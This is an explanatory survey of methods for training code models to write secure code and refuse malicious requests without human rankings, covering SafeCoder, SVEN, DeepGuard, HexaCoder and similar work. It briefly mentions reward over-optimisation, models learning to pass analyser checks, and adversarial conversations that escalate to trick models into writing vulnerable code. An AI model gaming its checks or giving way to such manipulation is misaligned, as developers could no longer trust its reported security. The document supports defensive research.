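# Training code language models for safety without human preference labels

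## What is a safe code model, and what can replace human preference labels?

A code model is a language model trained or used to write, complete or edit computer programs. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection that includes public source code. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and cause less harm. In the best-known method for this stage, people compare the model's answers and mark which is better. Each of these judgements is a human preference label.

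Researchers have made code models safer without asking anyone to rank answers. They have instead used training signals from public records of how programmers repaired faulty programs, software tools that detect many flaws automatically, and other models that write or judge examples.

### Two meanings of safety

For a code model, "safe" covers two behaviours. The first is writing secure code for ordinary requests, even when the user does not mention security. For example, if a user asks for Python code that loads a settings file in YAML format, the model should call `yaml.safe_load`, because plain `yaml.load` can let a hostile file run commands on the machine that reads it. A flaw like this, which an attacker can exploit, is called a vulnerability.

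The second behaviour is declining harmful requests, such as a request for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. Answering such a request with help for attacks or harmful software, whether working code or instructions, is malicious assistance. A model can also make the opposite error, over-refusal, by turning away a legitimate request because it resembles an attack, such as when a network administrator wants to scan her own machines.

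In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts and found that writers on "code security" often confuse refusing malicious requests with writing secure code. A refusal test records whether the model declined, while a vulnerability test inspects the code it wrote for a harmless task.

A model can respond safely to malicious requests and still write insecure code. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several training methods on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M. Before training, the model responded safely to 99.1% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but it wrote secure code for only 39.6% of the prompts in CodeLMSec, a vulnerability benchmark. Training can also improve one behaviour while worsening the other. A secure-coding method called ProSec raised the share of secure code on another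 benchmark from 64.9% to 75.5%, but the share of safe responses to the cyberattack requests fell from 99.1% to 82.5%. The drop did not appear on a second set of malicious requests, which university teams had written to attack code models, so it may depend on the style of prompt. Still, refusal depends on the intent behind a request, while secure coding depends on details of the answer that the user never mentioned.

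### How researchers identify a vulnerability

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of types of software weakness called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Liu, Diwan and colleagues count 943 types, each with its own CWE number. One of the most famous is CWE-89, SQL injection. For example, a web page might ask for an email address, and the program might paste whatever the visitor types into a database command. An attacker can then type part of a command instead of an address, and the database executes it. The usual fix is to pass the address to the database as data, separately from the command.

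The catalogue is a tree, so one mistake can fall under several entries. For example, a shopping-list program might ask how many items to store and then reserve that much memory without checking the number. This mistake falls under both CWE-20 (improper input validation) and the much narrower CWE-789 (memory allocation with an excessive size value).

A static analyser looks for such weaknesses in code without running it. GitHub's CodeQL builds a graph of a program's contents and structure and runs queries on it. For SQL injection, a query can look for a path from a visitor's input to a database command. This works well when the evidence is in the code itself. CodeQL is weaker at working out the size of a memory buffer, and it cannot settle questions that depend on the setting, such as which uploaded files count as dangerous. Analysers also cover only some weaknesses. Amazon's CodeGuru has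 131 documented detectors for Python, though these do not match CWE entries one to one. A model that learns only from an analyser's reports gets no signal about weaknesses for which the analyser has no rule.

CodeQL checked most of the programs in the first broad audit of a commercial code model. GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types, in June 2021. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave it 89 unfinished programs, each of which a careless completion could make vulnerable to one particular CWE. They collected up to 25 completions for each and checked by hand the cases that CodeQL could not handle. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

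The 40% figure comes from scenarios that the researchers deliberately chose to be risky, so it is not the rate for everyday code. They also counted only the one weakness that each scenario targeted, and they did not test whether the programs worked.

In one of the audit's database tasks, 6 of Copilot's 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When the researchers placed a securely written database function above the gap, none of 18 completions were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when the function was insecure. Copilot could evidently produce the secure pattern, but it was trained to produce the most likely continuation of the surrounding code, whether or not that code was good.

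Models have improved since then. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that in every model family it followed, the newest generation wrote more code that was both plausible and secure than the first. Results in 2026 still vary widely, however. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that closed frontier models gave working and secure answers to 72.8–74.9% of the short tasks in the CWEval benchmark. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents on larger tasks, and the best reached 25.1%.

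### How training on human rankings works

The simplest form of further training is supervised fine-tuning. The developers collect requests together with good example answers and adjust the model until it assigns those answers a high probability. For a request i and an example answer made up of tokens (words or parts of words) o₁, o₂ and so on, training reduces the sum

−log P(o₁ | i) − log P(o₂ | i, o₁) − …

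The sum is small when the model, given the request and the answer so far, already expects the next token of the example.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds two steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
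2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The first model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation) made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a single number, r. When people preferred answer a to answer b, training reduces

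−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers get equal scores, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If a leads by two points, σ is about 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The reward model thus learns to place preferred answers well above rejected ones.

The third step includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. Without this penalty, the model can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, so the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it can happen with any automatic score.

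People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this method, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they were mostly judging what a careful reader could see in the text.

### Why rankings suit code security poorly

Vulnerabilities are hard for people to see. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked software developers to compare pairs of programs, with three developers judging each pair. Their majority vote scored 84.9% when the question was which program was correct, but only 59.7% when it was which was more secure, where one program contained a vulnerability and the other was a repaired version. Chance would give 50%. The developers judged 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, and each tie earned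 half a point, so they picked the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%. They usually missed the difference rather than preferring the vulnerable program, yet they reported high or very high confidence in all of their security judgements. The test took its correct answers from a static analyser. The developers were generalists, so specialists might well have done better.

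Code review experiments suggest the same thing. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants, most of them working developers, to review a code change of about 140 lines with one planted vulnerability. At first, 66 found it. Another 20 found it after being told that the code contained a vulnerability, and 60 never did. Most of those 60 had reviewed a version that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Participants spotted SQL injection, a textbook case, much more easily.

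In *Less is More* (2022), reviewers who were told to look for security problems were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. But across all participants, only 37% found one of the two planted flaws and 53% found the other. A company that wanted good security rankings would have to brief its reviewers carefully and choose them for their expertise.

Such people are scarce, and the work is slow. The developers in Liu, Nguyen and colleagues' study took about nine minutes over each security or efficiency judgement. Assuming California's minimum wage, the researchers estimated that three judgements on a pair cost $6.10 on average. At that price, labelling one pair for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would cost about $200,000. A large company could afford that, but it would be paying for the judgement of generalists, and security specialists earn more than the minimum wage.

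Many flaws can be identified without anyone's opinion. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two short functions that are identical except that one creates a 2,048-bit encryption key and the other a 1,024-bit key, which is too short. A tired reviewer may miss the number, but an automatic rule catches it every time. Rankings are also only relative, so one answer is preferred even when both are open to SQL injection.

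The case is less clear-cut for malicious assistance, because no analyser can determine a user's intent. Human raters struggle with this too. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

### What takes the ranker's place

Five kinds of signal can stand in for the human ranker, and many methods combine several of them.

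- Repaired code comes from public repositories, where programmers record the changes that fix vulnerabilities. He and colleagues take the program before and after such a change (a patched pair), use CodeQL to confirm that the flaw has gone, and train the model towards the repaired version and away from the vulnerable one.
- Synthetic examples help where real ones are rare. A teacher model, usually a stronger one, writes them. Liu, Diwan and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-R1 the documentation of little-used security rules and had it write code that breaks them.
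- Machine-ranked pairs keep the format of a better and a worse answer but leave the marking to a program or a model. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had a large model criticise and revise a smaller model's code, and counted the revision as the better answer. Training a model on pairs like these is preference optimisation, whoever or whatever did the marking.
- Written rules tell a model what to check and what to refuse. It can write its answers with the rules in view and then learn from the answers that hold up, or another model can use the rules to judge them.
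- Automatic rewards replace the reward model with a verifier, meaning any automatic check that passes or fails an answer. It may be a static analyser, a set of tests, an attack on the running program or a judging model.

### What people still do

"Without human preference labels" means only that the safety training data contains no person's judgement that one model answer is better than another. Other human judgement is still involved, and some of it closely resembles a preference label. For example, a programmer who fixes a vulnerability has decided that the new version is better, although she was repairing her own software and not comparing a model's answers.

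*PurpCode* still relies on many human decisions. Liu, Diwan and colleagues chose CodeGuru as their analyser and set it to report only problems of medium severity or above. They wrote the rubric that defines malicious assistance for the judging model. They also gave a refusal without code 0.8 of the full reward on secure-coding tasks, which in effect determines how the model balances caution against usefulness. To check for over-refusal, they needed harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and six graduate students spent 24 person-hours picking 589 from more than 3,000 machine-written candidates. The teacher models that write or judge training examples may have learned from human rankings, in which case those preferences indirectly influence the code model.

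## How do filtered and repaired programs teach a model to write secure code?

A code model learns to write insecure code from the public code in its training data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how developers can counter this during pretraining by filtering vulnerable code out of the corpus or by changing the training objective to favour secure code. Researchers have also tried both methods on models that had already been pretrained. Filtering is the simpler idea, but the evidence for changing the objective is much stronger.

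### Removing vulnerable code

Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested filtering directly in *Taught by the Flawed*. They took 113,811 Python functions, each with a short description, from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code from GitHub. They ran every function through Bandit, a free static analyser for Python, which flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%, for faults such as outdated cryptography, passwords written into the code, and SQL injection. Xia and Alalfi discarded the flagged functions, leaving 106,846.

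They then trained two copies of CodeT5, a small model that can write a function from a description. One copy learned from all the functions and the other from the filtered set, with identical settings. They tested both on five tasks that are easy to implement insecurely: encrypting a string, looking up a user in a database, running a shell command, evaluating an expression and loading data from a file.

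The two models differed in security only on the database task. The model trained on everything pasted the username into the database command, which leaves it open to SQL injection. The model trained on filtered code used placeholders, the safe pattern, but repeated the same condition many times. Neither answer would run without repairs. Both models loaded the file safely. On the other three tasks, neither model wrote code that did the job, so security could not be judged, and one answer to the shell task repeated the same two lines 54 times.

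The entire difference therefore comes from one answer to one prompt. Xia and Alalfi submitted each prompt three times but got the same answer each time. CodeT5 had also been trained on plenty of unfiltered code before the experiment, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on filtered code from the start.

A larger experiment would still face two problems. Any flaws the analyser misses stay in the "clean" corpus, and according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analysers miss most flaws in logic, authentication, configuration and runtime behaviour. Analysers also raise false alarms. Xia and Alalfi had too many functions to check Bandit's reports by hand, so they probably threw away some good code.

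The other problem with filtering is that it removes insecure examples without adding secure ones. If a filter removes many of the functions that query a database, the model trains on less database code overall. A repaired program keeps the task and shows a more secure way to do it.

### SVEN and the first patched pairs

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduces SVEN, a method that uses such repairs for training. Its training data consists of 803 manually selected pairs of code before and after a patch, written in Python and C/C++ and covering nine CWEs.

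SVEN learns two prefixes without changing the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). A prefix is a block of numbers that the model processes before the user's text. The model tends to write secure code with one prefix and vulnerable code with the other. The second prefix is useful for studying attacks.

To train the prefixes, He and Vechev separated the parts of each program that the repair had changed from the parts it had left alone. Training drives the secure and vulnerable prefixes towards different code in the changed parts. In the unchanged parts, it penalises any departure from the original model's predictions, so that the model can still write working programs.

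He and colleagues took up this idea a year later in SafeCoder, the method behind the encryption-key example in the previous section. Unlike SVEN, which was designed for models that complete unfinished code, SafeCoder is for models that follow instructions. It trains the weights themselves and gets many of its pairs automatically.

### Why a security fix is a noisy label

Programmers record each set of changes to their software as a commit, with a short message describing it. An obvious way to collect patched pairs is to search for messages that mention a security fix, then label the code before the commit as vulnerable and the code after it as secure.

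Many of these labels are wrong. For example, a programmer who fixes an SQL injection might tidy up a neighbouring function in the same commit. The old version of that function is then labelled "vulnerable", although nothing was wrong with it, and the model learns to avoid harmless code. Some supposed fixes also don't work. Manual inspection catches such errors but takes a lot of work, which is one reason SVEN's dataset covers only nine CWEs.

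He and colleagues replaced most of the inspection with an analyser. They started from a very large number of public commits and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Commits from public GitHub projects | over 145 million |
| Commits with a relevant keyword in the message and only a small change (the limits were 40 lines and two files) | about 150,000 |
| Commits that CodeQL could analyse | about 25,000 |
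| Commits that removed every CodeQL report of a given weakness | 1,211 |
| Samples after rebalancing and cleaning | 465 |

The lighter filters came first because running CodeQL on millions of projects would take too many resources. CodeQL then failed on most of the 150,000 candidates, typically because it could not find other software that the project depended on.

The important step was to run CodeQL on the project before and after each commit. CodeQL had to report at least one instance of a weakness in the old version and none in the new one. This excluded commits that mentioned a fix but changed nothing relevant, and commits that repaired one flaw but left another of the same type. Only 4.9% of the analysed commits passed, though some of the others may have fixed flaws that CodeQL had no rule to detect.

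The check does not remove all the noise. CodeQL examined whole projects, but the training examples are single functions, so a harmless function changed in the same commit can still pass, though the limit on the size of the change makes this less likely. The pipeline also did not test whether the repaired program still worked.

The researchers also did some of the final cleaning by hand. Two CWEs dominated the 1,211 verified fixes, so they kept fewer samples of each. They removed a few samples that CodeQL had probably misjudged, and added ten examples of one memory error because its GitHub samples were too similar. The finished set covers 23 CWEs in six programming languages. Combined with SVEN's 803 pairs, the total is 1,268 pairs covering 25 CWEs.

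Each pair also needed a request that either version would satisfy. GPT-4 wrote these requests and was instructed to describe what the code does and leave out security. The model being trained therefore learns to write the secure version when the user has not asked for it.

### Training on the tokens that changed

On average, the repair accounts for only about 9% of the tokens in a program, or roughly 33 out of 367. SafeCoder concentrates training on these tokens. It compares the program before and after the repair and builds a mask, m, which is 1 for each token that differs and 0 for each token that the two versions share.

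For the secure version, SafeCoder adds the mask to the supervised fine-tuning loss from the previous section. In the same notation, training reduces

L_sec = −Σ mₜ · log P(oₜ | i, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

This is the masked likelihood loss. For the vulnerable version, training reduces

L_vul = −Σ mₜ · log(1 − P(oₜ | i, o₁ … oₜ₋₁))

This is the masked unlikelihood loss. It is small when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that make the program vulnerable.

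The example of the encryption key, which is of a type called RSA, shows how they work together. After `RSA.generate(bits=`, the secure version continues with 2048 and the vulnerable one with 1024. Suppose that each number is a single token, and that before training the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.30 and 1024 a probability of 0.60. Then

L_sec = −log 0.30 ≈ 1.20

L_vul = −log(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.92

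and the total is 2.12. If training raises the probability of 2048 to 0.90 and lowers that of 1024 to 0.05, the losses fall to about 0.11 and 0.05, and the total to 0.16.

The likelihood loss alone would not be enough to rule out the short key. Suppose the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.60. L_sec is then 0.51, wherever the remaining 0.40 goes. If 0.35 stays on 1024, the model will still write a weak key about a third of the time, and the unlikelihood loss, L_vul, is 0.43. If only 0.05 stays on 1024 and most of the 0.40 goes to 4096, which is also secure, L_vul falls to 0.05 while L_sec stays at 0.51.

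The mask prevents the losses from working against each other. For example, the line that imports the encryption library appears in both versions. Without the mask, the likelihood loss would raise the probability of that line's tokens while the unlikelihood loss lowered it.

SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary instruction data, either 33,000 coding examples or 18,000 conversations. At each step it draws one example at random and trains the model on the usual loss if the example is ordinary, or on L_sec + L_vul if it is a patched pair. Rare combinations of weakness and programming language would hardly ever be drawn, so SafeCoder duplicates their examples until each combination has at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. In repeated runs on one model, the duplication raised the average security score and made scores vary less.

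### What SafeCoder achieved

He and colleagues tested six small open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They wrote or borrowed 60 scenarios, collected 100 programs for each, and used CodeQL to check for the weakness that scenario tested. The models wrote secure code 59–70% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning and 89–93% of the time with SafeCoder.

The models kept most of their other abilities. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, all six scored 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than they did after ordinary tuning. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, five of the six did as well or better. The researchers call this "security-for-free", which slightly overstates the result, given the drop on HumanEval.

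The security score has two weaknesses. CodeQL both selected much of the training data and scored the test, so the models may have learned partly to pass its checks. Also, nobody ran the programs in the 60 scenarios to see whether they worked. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) says this omission may have inflated the reported gains.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on two models. The figures are percentages of secure programs:

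| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| Without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0 | 79.0 |
| Without the masks | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Without the newly collected pairs | 74.1 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning only | 62.9 | 69.9 |

The new data made the biggest difference. With only SVEN's 803 pairs, Phi-2 did no better than with ordinary tuning. This is partly because the researchers wrote 42 of the 60 scenarios to match the weaknesses and languages in the new data.

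Some scenarios also got worse, which the averages don't show. On StarCoder-1B, many scenarios went from 0% secure to 100%, including several in which a user could request files from outside the permitted folder. For the RSA key, the share of secure programs rose from 83% to 100% in Python, but it fell from 54% to 24% in Go and stayed at zero in Java. The share also fell from 81% to 5% for a database query in Go, and from 97% to 3% for a Python task that involved hashing a password (scrambling it before storage).

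The three tasks that got worse all scored above 80% when the researchers left out the newly collected pairs, so the new data seems to have caused the drop. For weak encryption keys, it contained only three examples in Go and one in Java. Scarcity cannot explain the password task, however, because there were 23 Python examples of weak cryptography. One possible reason is that the right fix depends on the setting. SHA-256 is a sound replacement for an outdated algorithm when a program checks a certificate, and StarCoder-1B scored 100% on that task. But it is a poor choice for passwords because it is so fast that an attacker can try huge numbers of guesses.

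### New code and new weaknesses

To find out whether a model learns only particular repairs or learns to be careful in general, He and colleagues ran another test with 15 Python scenarios whose CWEs did not appear in the training data. These weaknesses included writing a password into the code and logging a visitor's input without cleaning it.

The benefit mostly disappeared. Compared with ordinary tuning, the share of secure programs fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B and barely changed for CodeLlama-7B (49.3% to 50.4%) and Phi-2 (63.3% to 62.8%). Only Mistral-7B improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%. One would expect this from losses that act on a few specific tokens, since learning to prefer 2048 to 1024 doesn't teach a model anything about logs.

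The evidence is better for a more modest goal, transfer to new code with a familiar weakness. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four larger models: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained the models to reproduce handwritten secure examples, rather than training on patched pairs. They wrote 54 examples for each of four programming languages and checked them with CodeQL.

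To measure the effect, the researchers added up the severity scores of all the weaknesses in each model's code. Fine-tuning cut this total by 76–83% on average. However, the training examples were secure solutions to the same ten unfinished programs used in the test, so a model could do well by remembering them.

The researchers therefore tested the models on three new programs involving path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder), SQL injection and poorly protected credentials, all types of flaw covered in training. The improvement usually persisted, but its size varied. For GPT-4.1 in Python, fine-tuning reduced severity by 83% on the new programs, compared with 74% on the original ones. For DeepSeek in Java, the reduction was 61% on the new programs and 79% on the originals. Three programs are a small sample, but the results suggest that the models had learned more than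 the ten solutions.

Some weaknesses were much easier to train away than others. SQL injection disappeared in all four models, probably because the same short fix works almost everywhere. Improper input validation was harder, and o4-mini reduced it by only 33%. Valid input differs from program to program, so there is no standard line of code to learn.

Such a large effect from only 54 examples per language is surprising. These models probably knew the secure patterns already, and the training made them use those patterns more often. Prompting can have some of the same effect. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also asked the same four models, without any training, to write their own detailed security instructions and then follow them. This cut severity by 53–69%. Older models responded much less. When He and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to make its code secure, its share of secure programs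 rose only from 63.3% to 67.8%.

### DeepGuard and the layers below the output

In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused SVEN's 803 pairs to see whether a model could learn more from them. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers describing the token in its context. The model uses the last layer's numbers to predict the next token, and SVEN and SafeCoder base their losses on those predictions.

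Huang and colleagues suspected that this wastes information. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on each layer's numbers to see how well it could detect vulnerable code. In four of five models, the signal was strongest before the last layer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, for example, the probe's confidence fell from 0.89 at layer 9 to 0.33 at layer 36. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed no such drop.

Their method, DeepGuard, combines the numbers from the top four layers and feeds them to a small network that gives each token a security score between 0 and 1. A program's score s is the average over its tokens. For each patched pair, training reduces

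max(0, Δ − (s_sec − s_vul))

where Δ is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the secure version scores higher than the vulnerable one by at least Δ. Two further terms train the model to reproduce the secure version and keep it close to the original model.

DeepGuard also adjusts the model's token choices as it writes code. During training, it keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, which goes up when the token appears in secure programs and down when it appears in vulnerable ones. The token `subprocess`, part of a safer way to run system commands in Python, ended up at 0.75, and `format`, which programmers often use to paste text into commands, ended up at −1. When a user sends a prompt, DeepGuard adds these scores to the model's own scores for the next token, with more weight if the prompt looks risky.

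The researchers tested DeepGuard on 18 scenarios with both CodeQL and working tests to measure its functional-and-secure rate, the share of answers that both work and are secure. DeepGuard beat SVEN on all five models, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. The paper's figure of 11.9% is the relative improvement. On the two DeepSeek-Coder models, DeepGuard did worse than CodeGuard+, which restricts the model's output during generation and needs no extra training.

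However, more of this improvement may come from the steering than from the training. With steering switched off, the functional-and-secure rate of Seed-Coder-8B fell from 80.7% to 61.5%. The original model, with no security training, scored 61.8%, so the changed weights alone did not improve the rate for this model. Steering also reduced the number of coding problems the model solved, because it disfavours tokens that are often harmless. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder-8B solved 79.6% of the problems without steering and 72.1% with it.

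The explanation in terms of layers is also incomplete. DeepGuard worked better with the top four layers than with only the last one, which gave 73.8% on Seed-Coder-8B. But in all four models where the signal faded, the probe worked best on a lower layer that DeepGuard does not use.

Huang and colleagues also tested 12 scenarios in four CWEs that were absent from the training data. They report that DeepGuard's working programs remained mostly secure on all five models, while SVEN did noticeably worse on some of them. This looks better than SafeCoder's result, but the two tests used different scenarios, and one of the four CWEs, CWE-119, overlaps with the training data. It is a broad category of memory errors, and the model was trained on two of its narrower types, reading and writing outside the bounds of a buffer. One CWE-119 task, returning the array value at a position the user chooses,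 is almost the same as a task for one of the trained weaknesses. The other three CWEs are a fairer test, but the steering applies to any prompt, so a good score on them need not mean that the model learned a general lesson from the pairs.

If repairs mostly teach a model about the weaknesses they repair, each important weakness needs its own examples. Public commits supply these unevenly. SafeCoder's search of 145 million commits produced 76 usable pairs for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, but only one for files saved with the wrong access permissions. To fill such gaps, other researchers have used models to write the vulnerable programs.

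## How are training examples made when real vulnerabilities are scarce?

A language model can write a vulnerable program in seconds, and a teacher model can repair it. But the original program may not be vulnerable, and the repaired one may still be open to attack or may no longer work. Researchers therefore run an automatic check after each step and discard whatever fails it.

### Generate, verify, repair

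Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *HexaCoder*, built an early version of this loop. One of their own examples shows how it works:

1. **Choose a weakness.** Here it is CWE-190, integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space that holds it.
2. **Have a model write flawed code.** The example is a short C function that reads a whole number from the user and doubles it. On most machines, such a number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the user types 1,500,000,000, the doubled value does not fit and typically comes out as −1,294,967,296.
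3. **Confirm the flaw.** CodeQL reports an overflow at the line that does the doubling.
4. **Have a teacher model repair it.** GPT-4 receives the program, CodeQL's description and line number, and a hint about how to prevent this type of flaw. It explains the problem and then rewrites the code, adding the test `data > INT_MAX / 2 || data < INT_MIN / 2` before the multiplication. If the test is true, the program stops.
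5. **Check the repair.** CodeQL scans the new version and finds nothing.
6. **Keep the pair.** The model later trains on the repaired version with SafeCoder's masked likelihood loss, but without the unlikelihood loss.

GPT-4 also changed how the function handles invalid input. If the user typed a word instead of a number, the original function returned zero, but the repaired one prints an error message and shuts down the whole program. That might suit a small tool, but it could be a serious fault in a server, and CodeQL can't determine which kind of program the function is meant for.

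Hajipour and colleagues started with 2,042 flawed programs that older models had written for an earlier study, and GPT-4 repaired 1,776 of them (87%). The guidance in step 4 raised the repair rate in a smaller test with 30 programs for each of five weaknesses. GPT-4 repaired 43% when it had to find the flaw itself, 63% with CodeQL's report, and 84% with the report and the hint. The hints drew on advice that people had written in MITRE's catalogue and in another analyser's documentation.

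The researchers then trained several small models on the repaired programs. On the CodeLMSec benchmark, the number of vulnerable programs written by CodeGen-2B fell from 456 to 65, compared with 368 for SVEN. The training data accounts for only part of this drop, because HexaCoder also makes the model write in two steps. The model first sees only the lines that load software libraries and can add more, and then it writes the rest of the program. For the smaller CodeGen-350M, training alone cut the number of vulnerable Python programs from 281 to 174, and adding the two-step method cut it further to 81. The two-step method did not help without the training.

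### Does a model need to see the vulnerable version?

The loop spends a lot of effort on unwanted programs. In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether teacher models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could skip those programs and write secure code from the start. They took MITRE's pages on 44 CWEs, which describe each weakness and give code examples, and chose 78 combinations of weakness and programming language.

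In the vulnerable-first route, each teacher wrote ten flawed snippets for every combination, or 1,560 in total. A snippet counted as vulnerable only if CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube, both flagged it, and 475 met that standard. The teachers then wrote five repairs for each. Another scan and the removal of near-copies of test items left 856 pairs, covering 25 of the 44 CWEs.

On the secure-first route, the teachers wrote secure code directly, and the researchers kept only the snippets that neither analyser flagged. This produced 15,600 snippets covering all 44 CWEs and cost a little over $220 in model fees.

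Li and colleagues trained four models on each dataset, and also on a sample of the secure snippets about as large as the set of pairs. The table gives the percentage of secure programs on their benchmark, CWEBench, which has 93 scenarios:

| Training data | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGen2-7B | Mistral-7B | StarCoder-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 55.4 |
| 856 pairs | 64.4 | 49.0 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
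| 865 secure snippets | 61.9 | 49.1 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| 15,600 secure snippets | 69.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

When the datasets are the same size, the two routes perform almost equally, averaging 59.5% for the pairs and 59.8% for the secure snippets. The full secure set averages 65.2%, so the secure-first route helps mainly by making it easier to produce more data.

The comparison is imperfect because the small secure set covered all 78 combinations, while the pairs covered only 39. Li and colleagues also trained on the pairs with SafeCoder's losses but used ordinary supervised fine-tuning for the secure snippets. SafeCoder, by contrast, did worse without the loss that uses the vulnerable versions. Vulnerable examples can evidently help when there are only about a thousand pairs, but a developer who can generate many thousands of secure examples may not need them.

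Training on the pairs also hurt ordinary programming ability more than training on the full secure set. On HumanEval, the pairs lowered CodeGen2's score from 15.3% to 8.1% and StarCoder's from 11.7% to 6.7%. With the full secure set, CodeGen2 scored 16.3% and StarCoder 10.9%. The other two models improved with either dataset.

As with SafeCoder, CodeQL helped select the training data and also graded the test. Li and colleagues checked 291 of the programs that CodeQL had passed and found no flaws. This supports CodeQL's security results but doesn't show whether the programs worked, so they also used CWEval, which tests for both. With the full secure set, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose from 8.9% to 22.9% for CodeLlama and from 12.5% to 18.3% for Mistral. It barely changed for StarCoder (6.1% to 7.4%) or CodeGen2 (7.4% to 7.5%), even though CodeGen2 had gained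 8 points on CWEBench.

### Patching only the flawed lines

Zeng, Dabas and colleagues at Virginia Tech developed another version of the loop for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which some university teams defended code models and others attacked them. In *Data is All You Need (Almost)* (2025), they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a vulnerable function for each detector in CodeGuru's list, along with a secure counterpart with the same name and structure and no comments, so that the two would differ only in the flaw. Claude then read the vulnerable function and wrote a request that might have produced it.

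The secure versions still had to pass a CodeGuru scan. When the scan found a problem, it returned a description and the lines involved. The researchers gave Claude both, along with the full program, and told it to edit only those lines. CodeGuru then scanned the result, and the process repeated until the scan was clean, usually after a few rounds.

The Virginia Tech loop differs from HexaCoder in two ways. First, it sends failed repairs back for another try. Hajipour and colleagues gave GPT-4 one attempt at each program and dropped the failures, so flaws that are hard to repair were more likely to disappear from their data. Second, the loop tells Claude to limit its edits, which makes accidental changes less likely, although Claude still returns the whole program and might not follow the instruction.

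About three quarters of the team's 45,239 vulnerability examples came from simulated attacks. For example, Claude identified the techniques, such as escalating in small steps, that an opponent had used in conversations to trick the model into writing vulnerable code. The researchers sorted 983 of these techniques into seven groups. Claude then combined techniques from different groups into new conversations in which every reply was secure. The team built separate data to teach the model to refuse malicious requests.

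The models were tested on 1,000 requests designed to elicit vulnerable code. The rate of vulnerable answers fell from 27.8% for the original model to 14.4% and then 10.7% in successive versions, and to 6.7% in the final system. The final system also had a second model that could refuse a request before any code was written. A refusal contains no code for CodeGuru to flag, so the training data may not explain all of the last drop.

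### From rules to code, and from code to prompts

For PurpCode, Liu and colleagues needed vulnerable code for a different purpose. They used it to write requests that would tempt a model into making mistakes, so that the model could practise avoiding them. They gathered Python code from three sources and kept only the snippets in which an analyser certified a vulnerability:

| Source | Collected | Certified | Share | CWEs |
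|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software | 8,005 | 1,934 | 24.2% | 81 |
| Existing research datasets | 64,685 | 2,869 | 4.4% | 4 more |
| Code written to break a rule | 19,284 | 2,485 | 12.9% | 5 more |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 | 7.9% | 90 |

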